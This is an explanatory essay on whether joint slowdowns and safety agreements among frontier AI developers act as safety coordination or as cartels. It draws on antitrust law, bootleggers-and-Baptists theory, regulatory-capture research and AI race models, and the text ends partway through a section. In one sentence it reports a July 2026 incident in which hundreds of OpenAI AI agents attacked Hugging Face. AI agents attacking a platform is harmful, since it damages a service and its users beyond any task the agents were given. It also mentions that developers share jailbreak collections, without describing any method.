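# How to tell safety coordination among leading AI developers from a cartel

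## Why do safety coordination and a cartel look alike from outside?

Safety coordination among AI developers is cooperation between competing companies to reduce the dangers of the systems they build. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict competition, usually so that they can charge more or spend less. The two can have the same members and sometimes the same terms. Telling them apart became a practical problem in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) said publicly that their industry should slow down. Within a week, some of the companies' paying customers had sued, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement that makes chatbot subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

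Suppose four leading AI developers agree to stop work on models that can design their own successors. Outsiders would see new models arrive later and customers keep paying for the old ones. The developers may have acted because their own tests alarmed them. They may also have wanted to save money on training runs and earn more from existing products by delaying the models that would replace them. Output falls either way, and most of the evidence of their motives, such as test results and board papers, is held inside the companies. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) describes the policy problem that apparent collaboration on safety may mask an anticompetitive alliance.

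Here, "safety agreement" means any arrangement between competing developers that they justify on safety grounds, whatever its real purpose or effect.

### Collusion and exclusion

The word "cartel" covers two distinct harms, collusion and exclusion. Collusion occurs when rivals jointly restrict competition among themselves, for example over price, output or innovation. Exclusion keeps outsiders from competing, for example by denying them access to something they need or by raising their costs. Outsiders are the developers, customers and countries affected by an agreement they are not party to.

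Price-fixing and exclusion have different victims. When a price cartel holds back output, a competitor outside it usually gains because it picks up customers. Exclusion hurts that competitor, while the members may go on competing with each other as hard as before. Writers often treat the two harms as one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), for example, defines collusion to include cooperation at the expense of "market competitors, consumers, or society", and its examples range from price-fixing to agreements that restrict market entry.

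An agreement among leading developers can restrict competition among them, shut out other firms, do both or do neither. If four leaders pause together and leave everyone else free to continue, they restrict competition among themselves but give outsiders a chance to catch up. If the four kept racing but persuaded large customers to buy only models that had passed a very expensive test, they would be excluding other firms without colluding. Combining the pause with the test would reduce competition among the four and protect them from newcomers. If they only warn each other about a new hacking technique, it is hard to see either harm.

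Critics of the 2026 pacing proposals have made both accusations. The subscribers allege collusion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, alleges exclusion. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes his objection to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small firms cannot. Despite its title, much of the complaint in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* is also about exclusion, because it argues that regulation would strangle new companies. Evidence against one charge may not answer the other. For example, a wave of successful start-ups would weaken Sacks's claim but do little to rebut the subscribers'.

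The structure of the market makes both interpretations somewhat plausible at first. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found high fixed costs, low costs of serving each extra user and a strong tendency towards a few frontier producers. They worried that incumbents might deter entry through predatory pricing or strategic lobbying. They also noted that concentration could help safety, since competitive pressure may push producers to deploy sooner and spend less on safety research. Their data are from 2023, but the dilemma remains. Any agreement, whatever its purpose, is easier to reach and police when it has few members.

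### From sharing threats to setting the pace

Safety agreements differ greatly in how close they come to what companies compete on. Agreements to share information about threats are the least risky. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has run one since March 2025. Its *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

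Information of this sort is mostly useless for fixing prices. In a 2014 statement quoted by Brookings, the two US federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called cyber threat data very technical and very different from competitively sensitive information. That term means information on prices, costs, customers, output or product plans that would help rivals align their conduct. The distinction is less clear for AI, because a warning that an unreleased model has reached some dangerous capability also reveals to rivals how far along that model is.

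Common tests and standards carry more risk. The Forum has used its sharing arrangement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models, a looser arrangement described in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Neither exercise determines who may sell a model. The danger to competition grows when companies must pass a test to do business, because whoever writes the test can choose one that its own models already pass. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

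Some AI safety material is dangerous to publish, and the Forum plans to develop resources that it considers too sensitive for public release. A newcomer who can't see the material behind a test will find the test harder to pass, even if the material is kept secret for honest reasons.

The riskiest kind of safety agreement is a pacing agreement, which limits how fast members develop or release more capable models, up to a full pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed design in 2023, which Felstead summarizes. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers are notified and halt their own similar work. Everyone resumes only after an investigation, once the models meet set safety thresholds. Unlike sharing a jailbreak, this design lets one company's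 failed test shut down another company's product line.

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Why not slow down alone?

A sceptic might ask why a company needs its rivals' consent to be careful if the danger is real. The standard answer comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time. Careful development takes time and money, so a company that cuts its safety spending gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to do the same. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating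 but each expects to gain by defecting.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs are illustrative, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. So A goes fast whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had kept an agreement to be careful.

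If we relabel "careful" as "keep the price high" and "fast" as "cut the price", the same table, with the same numbers, describes a price cartel. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective-action problem for the companies in it, though a mostly welcome one for consumers. The two cases differ in how they affect people outside the table, who escape a hazard when developers agree to be careful but lose a discount when sellers agree to keep prices up. Because companies respond to the payoffs in the table, their conduct can look the same in both cases. They seek an agreement, watch each other for cheating and complain about rivals who stay out.

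Askell and colleagues' argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they concede that this may not hold. They also note that drug companies race to market without a general collapse in safety, which they attribute to regulation, liability and market forces that make unsafe products costly for the seller. A law that binds every developer could therefore serve the same purpose as an agreement between rivals.

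*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's position that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. It also cites the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, after which none did. That is weak evidence of competitive pressure, since some of them may have disagreed with the letter.

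Companies have slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, whose models anyone can download. Six weeks is about a third of that lead, so a developer could delay once, and perhaps twice, without losing it. This suggests that the collective-action argument is strong for long pauses but fairly weak for short ones.

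If a group of leading developers pauses and outsiders do not, the outsiders catch up and the hazard remains, but now it comes from companies that never agreed to any limits. The group's members therefore have a real safety reason to want outsiders bound too, and members of a cartel want the same thing when they fear new entrants.

### The minimum of antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between companies, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that slows down entirely on its own does not violate it. Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to each company deciding individually to slow its own progress.

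Courts mostly judge agreements by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without hearing their justification. Under the rule of reason, which applies to most agreements, it weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The choice of test may decide the case for a pacing agreement, because a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court classed as a naked restriction of output. State attorneys general and private parties can sue as well as the federal agencies, and private parties may recover three times their losses.

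Even the gentler legal test weighs only benefits to competition, and a lower chance of catastrophe may not count as one. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar public-safety defence from an engineers' association. An agreement could therefore be illegal but good for the world, or survive in court but leave outsiders worse off. A verdict would help an outside observer judge whether an agreement is safety coordination or a cartel, but it wouldn't settle the question.

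Felstead points out that the features that make a pause hold (commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defectors) also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. Honest developers therefore make a pause easier to prosecute when they make it more effective.

### Intent, effect and safeguards

Much of the public argument about AI "cartels" mixes up three questions: what the parties intend, what the agreement does, and whether its terms would stop abuse if the parties had bad intentions.

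Intent gets the most attention but is probably the least useful way to tell safety coordination from a cartel. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he also described the companies as commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Both can be true of the same executive. A sincere agreement can still do harm, and a commercial benefit does not prove bad faith, because almost any rule that an incumbent can live with will benefit it somewhat. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as though they cared only about profit, an assumption they call implausible but use as a worst case.

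An agreement's effect is the difference it makes to output, prices, entry and the hazard itself. The effect may not match the motive, since a sincere pause can do harm by handing the lead to a careless outsider, and a cynical one can do good by stopping a dangerous training run. Effects are hard to judge because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the agreement, or whether it would have ended in disaster.

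To judge the safeguards, a reviewer assumes the signatories want to collude and checks whether the contract would stop them. Felstead asks for conditions that would keep a pause from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends a narrow scope, limits on exchanges of sensitive information, independent decision-making, and rules on participation and governance.

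Some terms that look like safeguards for the public mainly protect the coordinating developers. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as wanting verification so that a bad actor could not use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". Verification of this kind protects members from one another, and a price cartel would welcome the same audit. Customers and start-ups depend on the terms that set what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, all of which Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify. It matters a great deal to these outsiders whether the adjudicator answers to the members.

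An outside observer cannot see the parties' intentions, and the effects of an agreement may take months or years to appear. The observer can read the terms as soon as the parties sign, but only if they are published, and even the terms of the mildest agreements may not be. The Frontier Model Forum has published the categories of information its members share, but Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

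## What does the Baptists-and-bootleggers account explain, and what does it miss?

"Baptists and bootleggers" describes a coalition in which one group supports a rule for moral reasons and another because it profits from it. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase in 1983, when he was executive director of the FTC. His example was laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws as a moral cause, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Critics of AI safety rules now cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers.

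### How the coalition works

Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he started from a puzzle. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that people in the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some were afraid that he would get rid of the rules.

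He concluded that everyone was protecting their own interests. Regulators want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement simple and stay out of trouble with legislators, so they like plain rules that apply to everybody. Companies and unions want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully written rule can protect them while citizens believe it serves only the public. In the Sunday case, the Baptists get their law, the bootleggers get a day without competition, and the officials get a rule that is easy to administer.

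In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists make the public argument and later watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Yandle thinks neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

The 1999 article also covers the form of rule each group prefers, which the original left out. Baptists might happily ban drinking alcohol on Sundays as well as selling it. Bootleggers would never support a drinking ban, because they need customers who drink and, in Yandle's words, "want to limit competition, not intake".

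Yandle found the same preference in pollution law. A performance standard limits a plant's emissions and lets the owner find the cheapest way to comply. A specification standard requires a particular technology, which suits companies that already use it or hold the patent. Specification standards also tend to be stricter for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses have a similar effect because they exempt those already operating. He doubts that any company has ever lobbied for a tax on emissions, the alternative economists like.

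His favourite case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to have scrubbers, devices that clean its exhaust, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. That removed much of the reason to buy low-sulphur coal from the western states. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East celebrated, and so did most environmental groups.

Sometimes a plain limit on output is enough to raise the profits of a company it applies to, as long as most of the lost output belongs to others. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser also restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% from a year earlier, though it's unclear from one quarter how much of the gain came from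 the restrictions.

Yandle later wrote a book on the theory with the contemporary economist Adam Smith. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* summarizes their claim that a regulation needs support from both groups to emerge and endure. This claim is hard to test, because almost any lasting rule makes money for someone. Yandle remarked in 1999 that once people learn the theory they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. If bootleggers can be found that easily, finding one behind a particular rule is weak evidence of anything.

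### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new AI safety law requires tests, audits and paperwork that cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 5% for one with $200 million, which could be its whole profit margin.

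The large developer still has to pay its own $10 million, so it gains only if the law brings in more than that in profit. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales to break even, which is an eighth of the small developer's revenue. The large developer can gain even if the small one stays in business, as long as the law makes the small one raise its prices or drop a product and enough of its customers switch to the large developer.

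Now suppose the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois's SB 315.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The small developer now pays nothing, and the largest one pays $10 million without gaining an advantage over it. A critic who says that such a law would crush start-ups has to explain how, since start-ups don't bear its cost. But the threshold doesn't protect a mid-sized challenger, which may be the competitor the largest developer worries about most. A challenger with $600 million in revenue pays a share of its revenue about 80 times as large as the largest developer's. A developer that grows just past $500 million also takes on a new cost of 2% of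 its revenue, which gives it a reason to stay below the threshold.

Exempting companies below a revenue threshold also weakens safety, because revenue is a poor measure of capability. A newcomer with billions from investors but few customers could train a very dangerous model and stay exempt.

Revenue may also be the wrong measure of the burden. An economist at a US think tank told researchers in 2024 that regulatory barriers to entry don't really matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $10 million compliance bill would be 1% of that. This argument is strong for newcomers trying to build frontier models, whose main obstacle is the price of computing. It is weaker for small companies with cheaper, specialized models, if the law covers them too. It also leaves out delay, since a six-month wait for approval could hurt a newcomer more than the compliance bill.

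### The charge against AI developers

Yandle applied his theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke licences. Yandle casts Altman as a Baptist for his warnings about the survival of humanity, but thinks he may also be a bootlegger, because a company that moves first can help set the standards for everyone else. Microsoft soon backed licensing too, and Google called for regulation. Yandle concedes that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

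Most of Yandle's argument is about exclusion, but he has one worry about collusion. Some regulators favour "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside officials. Yandle expects participants to learn what their competitors are developing while the government looks on, and to compete less hard as a result. He adds that companies and countries outside the arrangement might then become the only source of major new products. If so, any resulting cartel would have trouble lasting.

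The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the case in more economic detail. It casts safety advocates as sincere Baptists and says that their alliances with industry "need not be cynical", since some people in the industry share their concerns. It attributes the bootleggers' motive to fierce competition. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technological lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. These facts show why a developer might want to exclude rivals, but they also suggest that none had managed it when the institute published its essay.

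R Street would rather leave the rules to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, which would compete to offer good governance. That would deny bootleggers the force of law, their most powerful tool. But private standards written by competitors bring back the problem that the Chamber of Commerce's antitrust expert warned about, and competition among private bodies is a safeguard only if developers can't all settle on one standard-setter.

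Other critics focus on expertise. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the R Street Institute's site, argues that lawmakers who don't understand AI turn to the companies they want to regulate, and end up with guardrails that "double as moats". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast technical change and concentrated resources make the problem worse. The worry is reasonable, but companies can use their superior knowledge to argue for weak rules as easily as for strict ones.

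### What research on regulatory capture found

These critics fear a form of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a good rule that a company successfully lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that lawmakers wrote without industry influence.

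Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. Most did not think US policy was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

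One doubter said that developers had no interest in regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since developers now have paying subscribers. A former congressional staffer gave a more durable explanation, that a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law. It would then have little extra to spend, while its competitors would have to catch up.

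Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at press reports instead. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, then searched 100 news articles by hand and found 249 examples. The arguments that most often accompanied these examples were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. These are arguments for fewer rules, so they would do little to help a company that wanted strict licensing.

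The sample explains some of this. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, when companies had new rules to resist. The list is also broad, counting breaches of privacy and labour law as capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

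Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower idea, that companies win by flooding regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture regulators through comments alone. However, comments are only the public part of lobbying, and the researchers did not measure what agencies did with them.

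They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. To prove it, someone would have to show that the group's influence produced the rule and that the rule harmed the public.

### Developers who lobby against rules

Leading developers often push for weaker rules, but we would expect them to push for strict ones if they were mainly bootleggers. Wei and colleagues' experts described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Birhane and colleagues report that in the United States, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta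 formed a political fund, with tens of millions of dollars pledged, to promote "industry-friendly policies".

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, so this concession somewhat weakens its case. It presents capture of the regulator by groups that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers, as the greater risk. The bootleggers would then be these professions rather than the companies that sell AI.

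Safety work can help a company avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers use tests and technical safeguards to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a proposed California law in 2024. He wrote that the science of AI testing was young, and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge interpret such statements but do not measure their effect, and Amodei may have been right about the science. But a developer that asks for flexible rules because the tests are immature is not asking for a specification standard.

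This evidence does not completely clear the developers. A company can oppose an expensive rule in one capital and support a rule in another that mostly burdens its rivals, so it will seem to be against regulation in one place and for it in the other. The evidence also predates September 2026, when the heads of several developers called for a slowdown. The interviews are from early 2024, and Birhane's articles stop in 2025.

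Yandle's theory also applies to deregulation. There, the Baptists can be people who sincerely fear losing an AI race to China, allied with companies that want fewer rules. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on her time in government, found that the pattern persists from one administration to the next while the moral arguments change. Companies can also profit from alleging regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such allegations when they come from companies with something to gain, and they name Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, as an example.

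### What profit does and does not show

A safety rule is not necessarily a pretext just because a developer would profit from it. If a model really could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule against releasing it would prevent the same harm whether or not the rule made money for its supporters.

Profit is also poor evidence about motive. Suppose a developer that cares about safety would support some rule 90% of the time, and one that cares only about money would support it just as often because it hurts competitors. An observer would learn nothing about a developer's motive from its support. Now suppose another rule costs the developer money and gives it no advantage, and the first kind of developer would support it 60% of the time and the second 10%. An observer who began with even odds should put the chance that a developer supporting this rule cares about safety at about 86%. These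 numbers are invented, and a company may accept a costly rule to look responsible or to head off a harsher one, but its support is still better evidence that it cares about safety than support for a rule it profits from.

A company rarely has a single motive, because its safety researchers, salespeople and investors can support the same policy for different reasons.

The source of the profit is more informative. The bootleggers made money from drinking that the Sunday law had failed to prevent, so their profits were a sign that the law wasn't working. A developer that keeps selling its existing models during a pause also makes money, but if the danger lies in more capable models, those sales don't show that the pause has failed. Sales by a company outside the agreement would show failure if customers were switching to a model as dangerous as the ones being held back.

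### What the account predicts

Yandle's theory is most useful for predicting which version of a rule the party that profits from it will prefer. His observations about liquor and pollution apply fairly directly to AI.

| Choice in the rule | Version that favours an incumbent | Version that favours it less |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Release of new models | Dangerous activity by anyone, including work inside the incumbent |
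| How to comply | A named test that the incumbent already runs | Any method that shows a model is within a safety limit |
| Existing models | Exempt | Subject to the same limit |
| Cost of compliance | The same fixed sum for every developer | Rises with revenue or computing used |

By this standard, a pause on new models looks suspicious. It lets members keep selling their current products but bars the ones that would replace them, which is about as strict as a rule on new sources can get. Who gives up the most output also matters, as it did with the owl. If the four leading developers pause and outsiders continue, the leaders bear most of the lost output. If a law extends the pause to every developer just as an outsider is about to overtake the leaders, they lose much less and may gain overall.

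The features in the middle column can also have innocent explanations. In Yandle's account, regulators like simple, uniform rules whether or not anyone lobbies for them. A required test may be the only one that works, and nobody can write a good performance standard for a danger they can't measure. Existing models may deserve an exemption because millions of people have used them without disaster. A revenue threshold benefits the companies below it, and challengers can also gain an advantage by seeking an exemption. Two of Wei and colleagues' experts brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it.

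Lobbying over amendments is therefore better evidence of a developer's motives than the text of a rule alone. Suppose a developer supports a mandatory safety test, and someone proposes letting companies prove the same level of safety in another way. If the developer accepts the change, or objects with evidence that the alternative would miss real dangers, the case for calling it a bootlegger gets weaker. If it fights the change and can't explain why the other method is less safe, it is behaving as Yandle would expect of a bootlegger.

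## When would a joint slowdown benefit the public and not only its members?

A joint slowdown benefits the public if the harm it prevents is greater than what everyone outside the agreement loses from the delay. The members' own savings don't count in that comparison.

As an illustration, suppose two developers would each save 3 (in billions of dollars, say) by slowing down together, because neither would have to match the other's next training run. Their total gain is 6. If they keep racing, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs the public 100. Slowing down cuts the chance to 2%, so the public's expected loss falls from 10 to 2, a gain of 8. Customers lose 3 by waiting longer for better models, so the public's net gain is 5.

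If customers badly need the new models, they might lose 20 from the delay, which leaves the public with a net loss of 12. If the developers have already fixed the flaw that caused the danger, the slowdown prevents no harm and the public loses 3.

| | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result for the public | Developers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, cheap delay | 8 | 3 | +5 | 6 |
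| Real hazard, costly delay | 8 | 20 | −12 | 6 |
| Hazard already fixed | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

The developers gain 6 every time, so their willingness to sign shows nothing about public benefit.

The size of the possible accident matters more than anything else in the table. If an accident would cost the public 1,000, the same slowdown avoids 80 in expected harm, so the public is still 60 better off after a delay that costs customers 20. People who expect an enormous catastrophe will therefore approve of almost any slowdown that works, while sceptics will approve of very few, even if both groups reason correctly.

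*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out the conditions under which a single company, acting in its own interest, would release a risky product at the time the public would choose. The company pays for only part of the damage from an accident and captures only part of the benefit from a safe product. Its timing is right when the damage it escapes per dollar of damage it pays for equals the benefit customers keep per dollar the company earns. Suppose an accident costs $100, the developer would pay $10 of that, and customers keep $2 of benefit for every $1 the developer earns. The developer escapes $9 of damage for every $1 it pays, so it releases too soon. It would release at the right time if it were liable for about $33, and would wait too long if it were liable for $60.

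### Races in which everyone cuts corners

Most of the theory behind joint slowdowns is about races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and between 0 and 1 to each rival, with a lower value the more hostile the teams are.

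Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level. The table shows the results of their formulas for very hostile teams, in a race where the luckiest team gains twice as much from its capability as it would from dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
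| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so its own carelessness probably won't matter, but skipping a precaution still improves its odds by about as much as it would with fewer rivals. More information is also dangerous, because a leader that knows the runner-up is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

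However, adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When capability matters twice as much as in the table and the teams are half as hostile, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if the teams are not very hostile and capability matters little.

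Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it from safety to speed, and that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. A company that wanted fewer competitors for commercial reasons could cite both papers. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include customers, so it leaves out any harm a merger would do to them.

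The need for an agreement also depends on who suffers from carelessness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hits everyone, but in *To regulate or not* (2019) a careless developer risks a setback that only it suffers. Such a developer already has some reason to be careful, so the case for an agreement is weaker. Even so, people may not be careful enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but added to a risk borne only by the participant who made them. The results suggest that a taste for risk, early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can all lead to unsafe choices. The participants weren't running companies, so this is only modest evidence about developers.

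Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three frontier developers. In the main scenario, each puts half its computing into capability research, and they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximized the developers' joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. If one developer slowed to that pace alone, it would achieve only 27% of that reduction. When Gan assumes 25% instead of 75%, the common rule cuts the chance to about 4%.

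The 69-month figure reflects only the members' interests. Three developers acting together would accept another month of delay for a very small reduction in risk, about a thirtieth of what a racing developer would demand. But Gan's calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which would favor a shorter slowdown, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies, which would favor a longer one.

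Gan's scenario also depends on safety research continuing during the delay. If developers learned nothing from the research, going slower would only expose everyone to the danger for longer, and developers would choose not to slow down even if they acted together.

Sometimes developers need little more than reassurance that their rivals will wait. In one version of Choi and colleagues' model, a reliable safety test is coming, and releasing before it arrives is a bad bet for the two developers together. Each will wait or release depending on what it expects the other to do, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. An agreement to wait would therefore largely enforce itself. If being first is worth more, each developer releases early whatever the other does, and only a binding agreement will stop them. Early release is also more likely when the two technologies tend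 to share flaws. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so each developer expects to face a competitor if its own technology turns out to be safe.

Choi and colleagues also found cases in which companies wait too long even without an agreement to slow down. When tests are unreliable, each company would rather let the other release first and learn from the result. A joint slowdown would not help in these cases.

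Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, danger arises only when the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The companies race if the danger is low, may race or hold back if it is moderate, and cannot both keep racing if it is high enough. When they hold back, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond current safety knowledge and waits for that knowledge or its rival to catch up, while the rival continues at full speed.

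Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually raises the risk, but teams in their older model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take less care. Companies that can respond over time can also use the information to check that the other is holding back. Sharing progress reports is therefore more useful alongside a working agreement than without one, though the reports are also competitively sensitive information.

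### When companies coordinate on the good itself

In the models of Gan, Choi and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, developers gain nothing by slowing down except a lower chance of disaster. They save no money and earn nothing extra by keeping old products on sale. These models are therefore a poor guide to a slowdown whose members want to save money. Research on environmental agreements is more useful for such cases.

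In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) studied two companies with competing products. Each company first decides how much to invest in making its product more sustainable, for example by giving farm animals better living conditions, and then decides how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product. Schinkel and Spiegel compared what happens when the companies make both decisions separately, coordinate only on sustainability, coordinate only on output, or coordinate on both.

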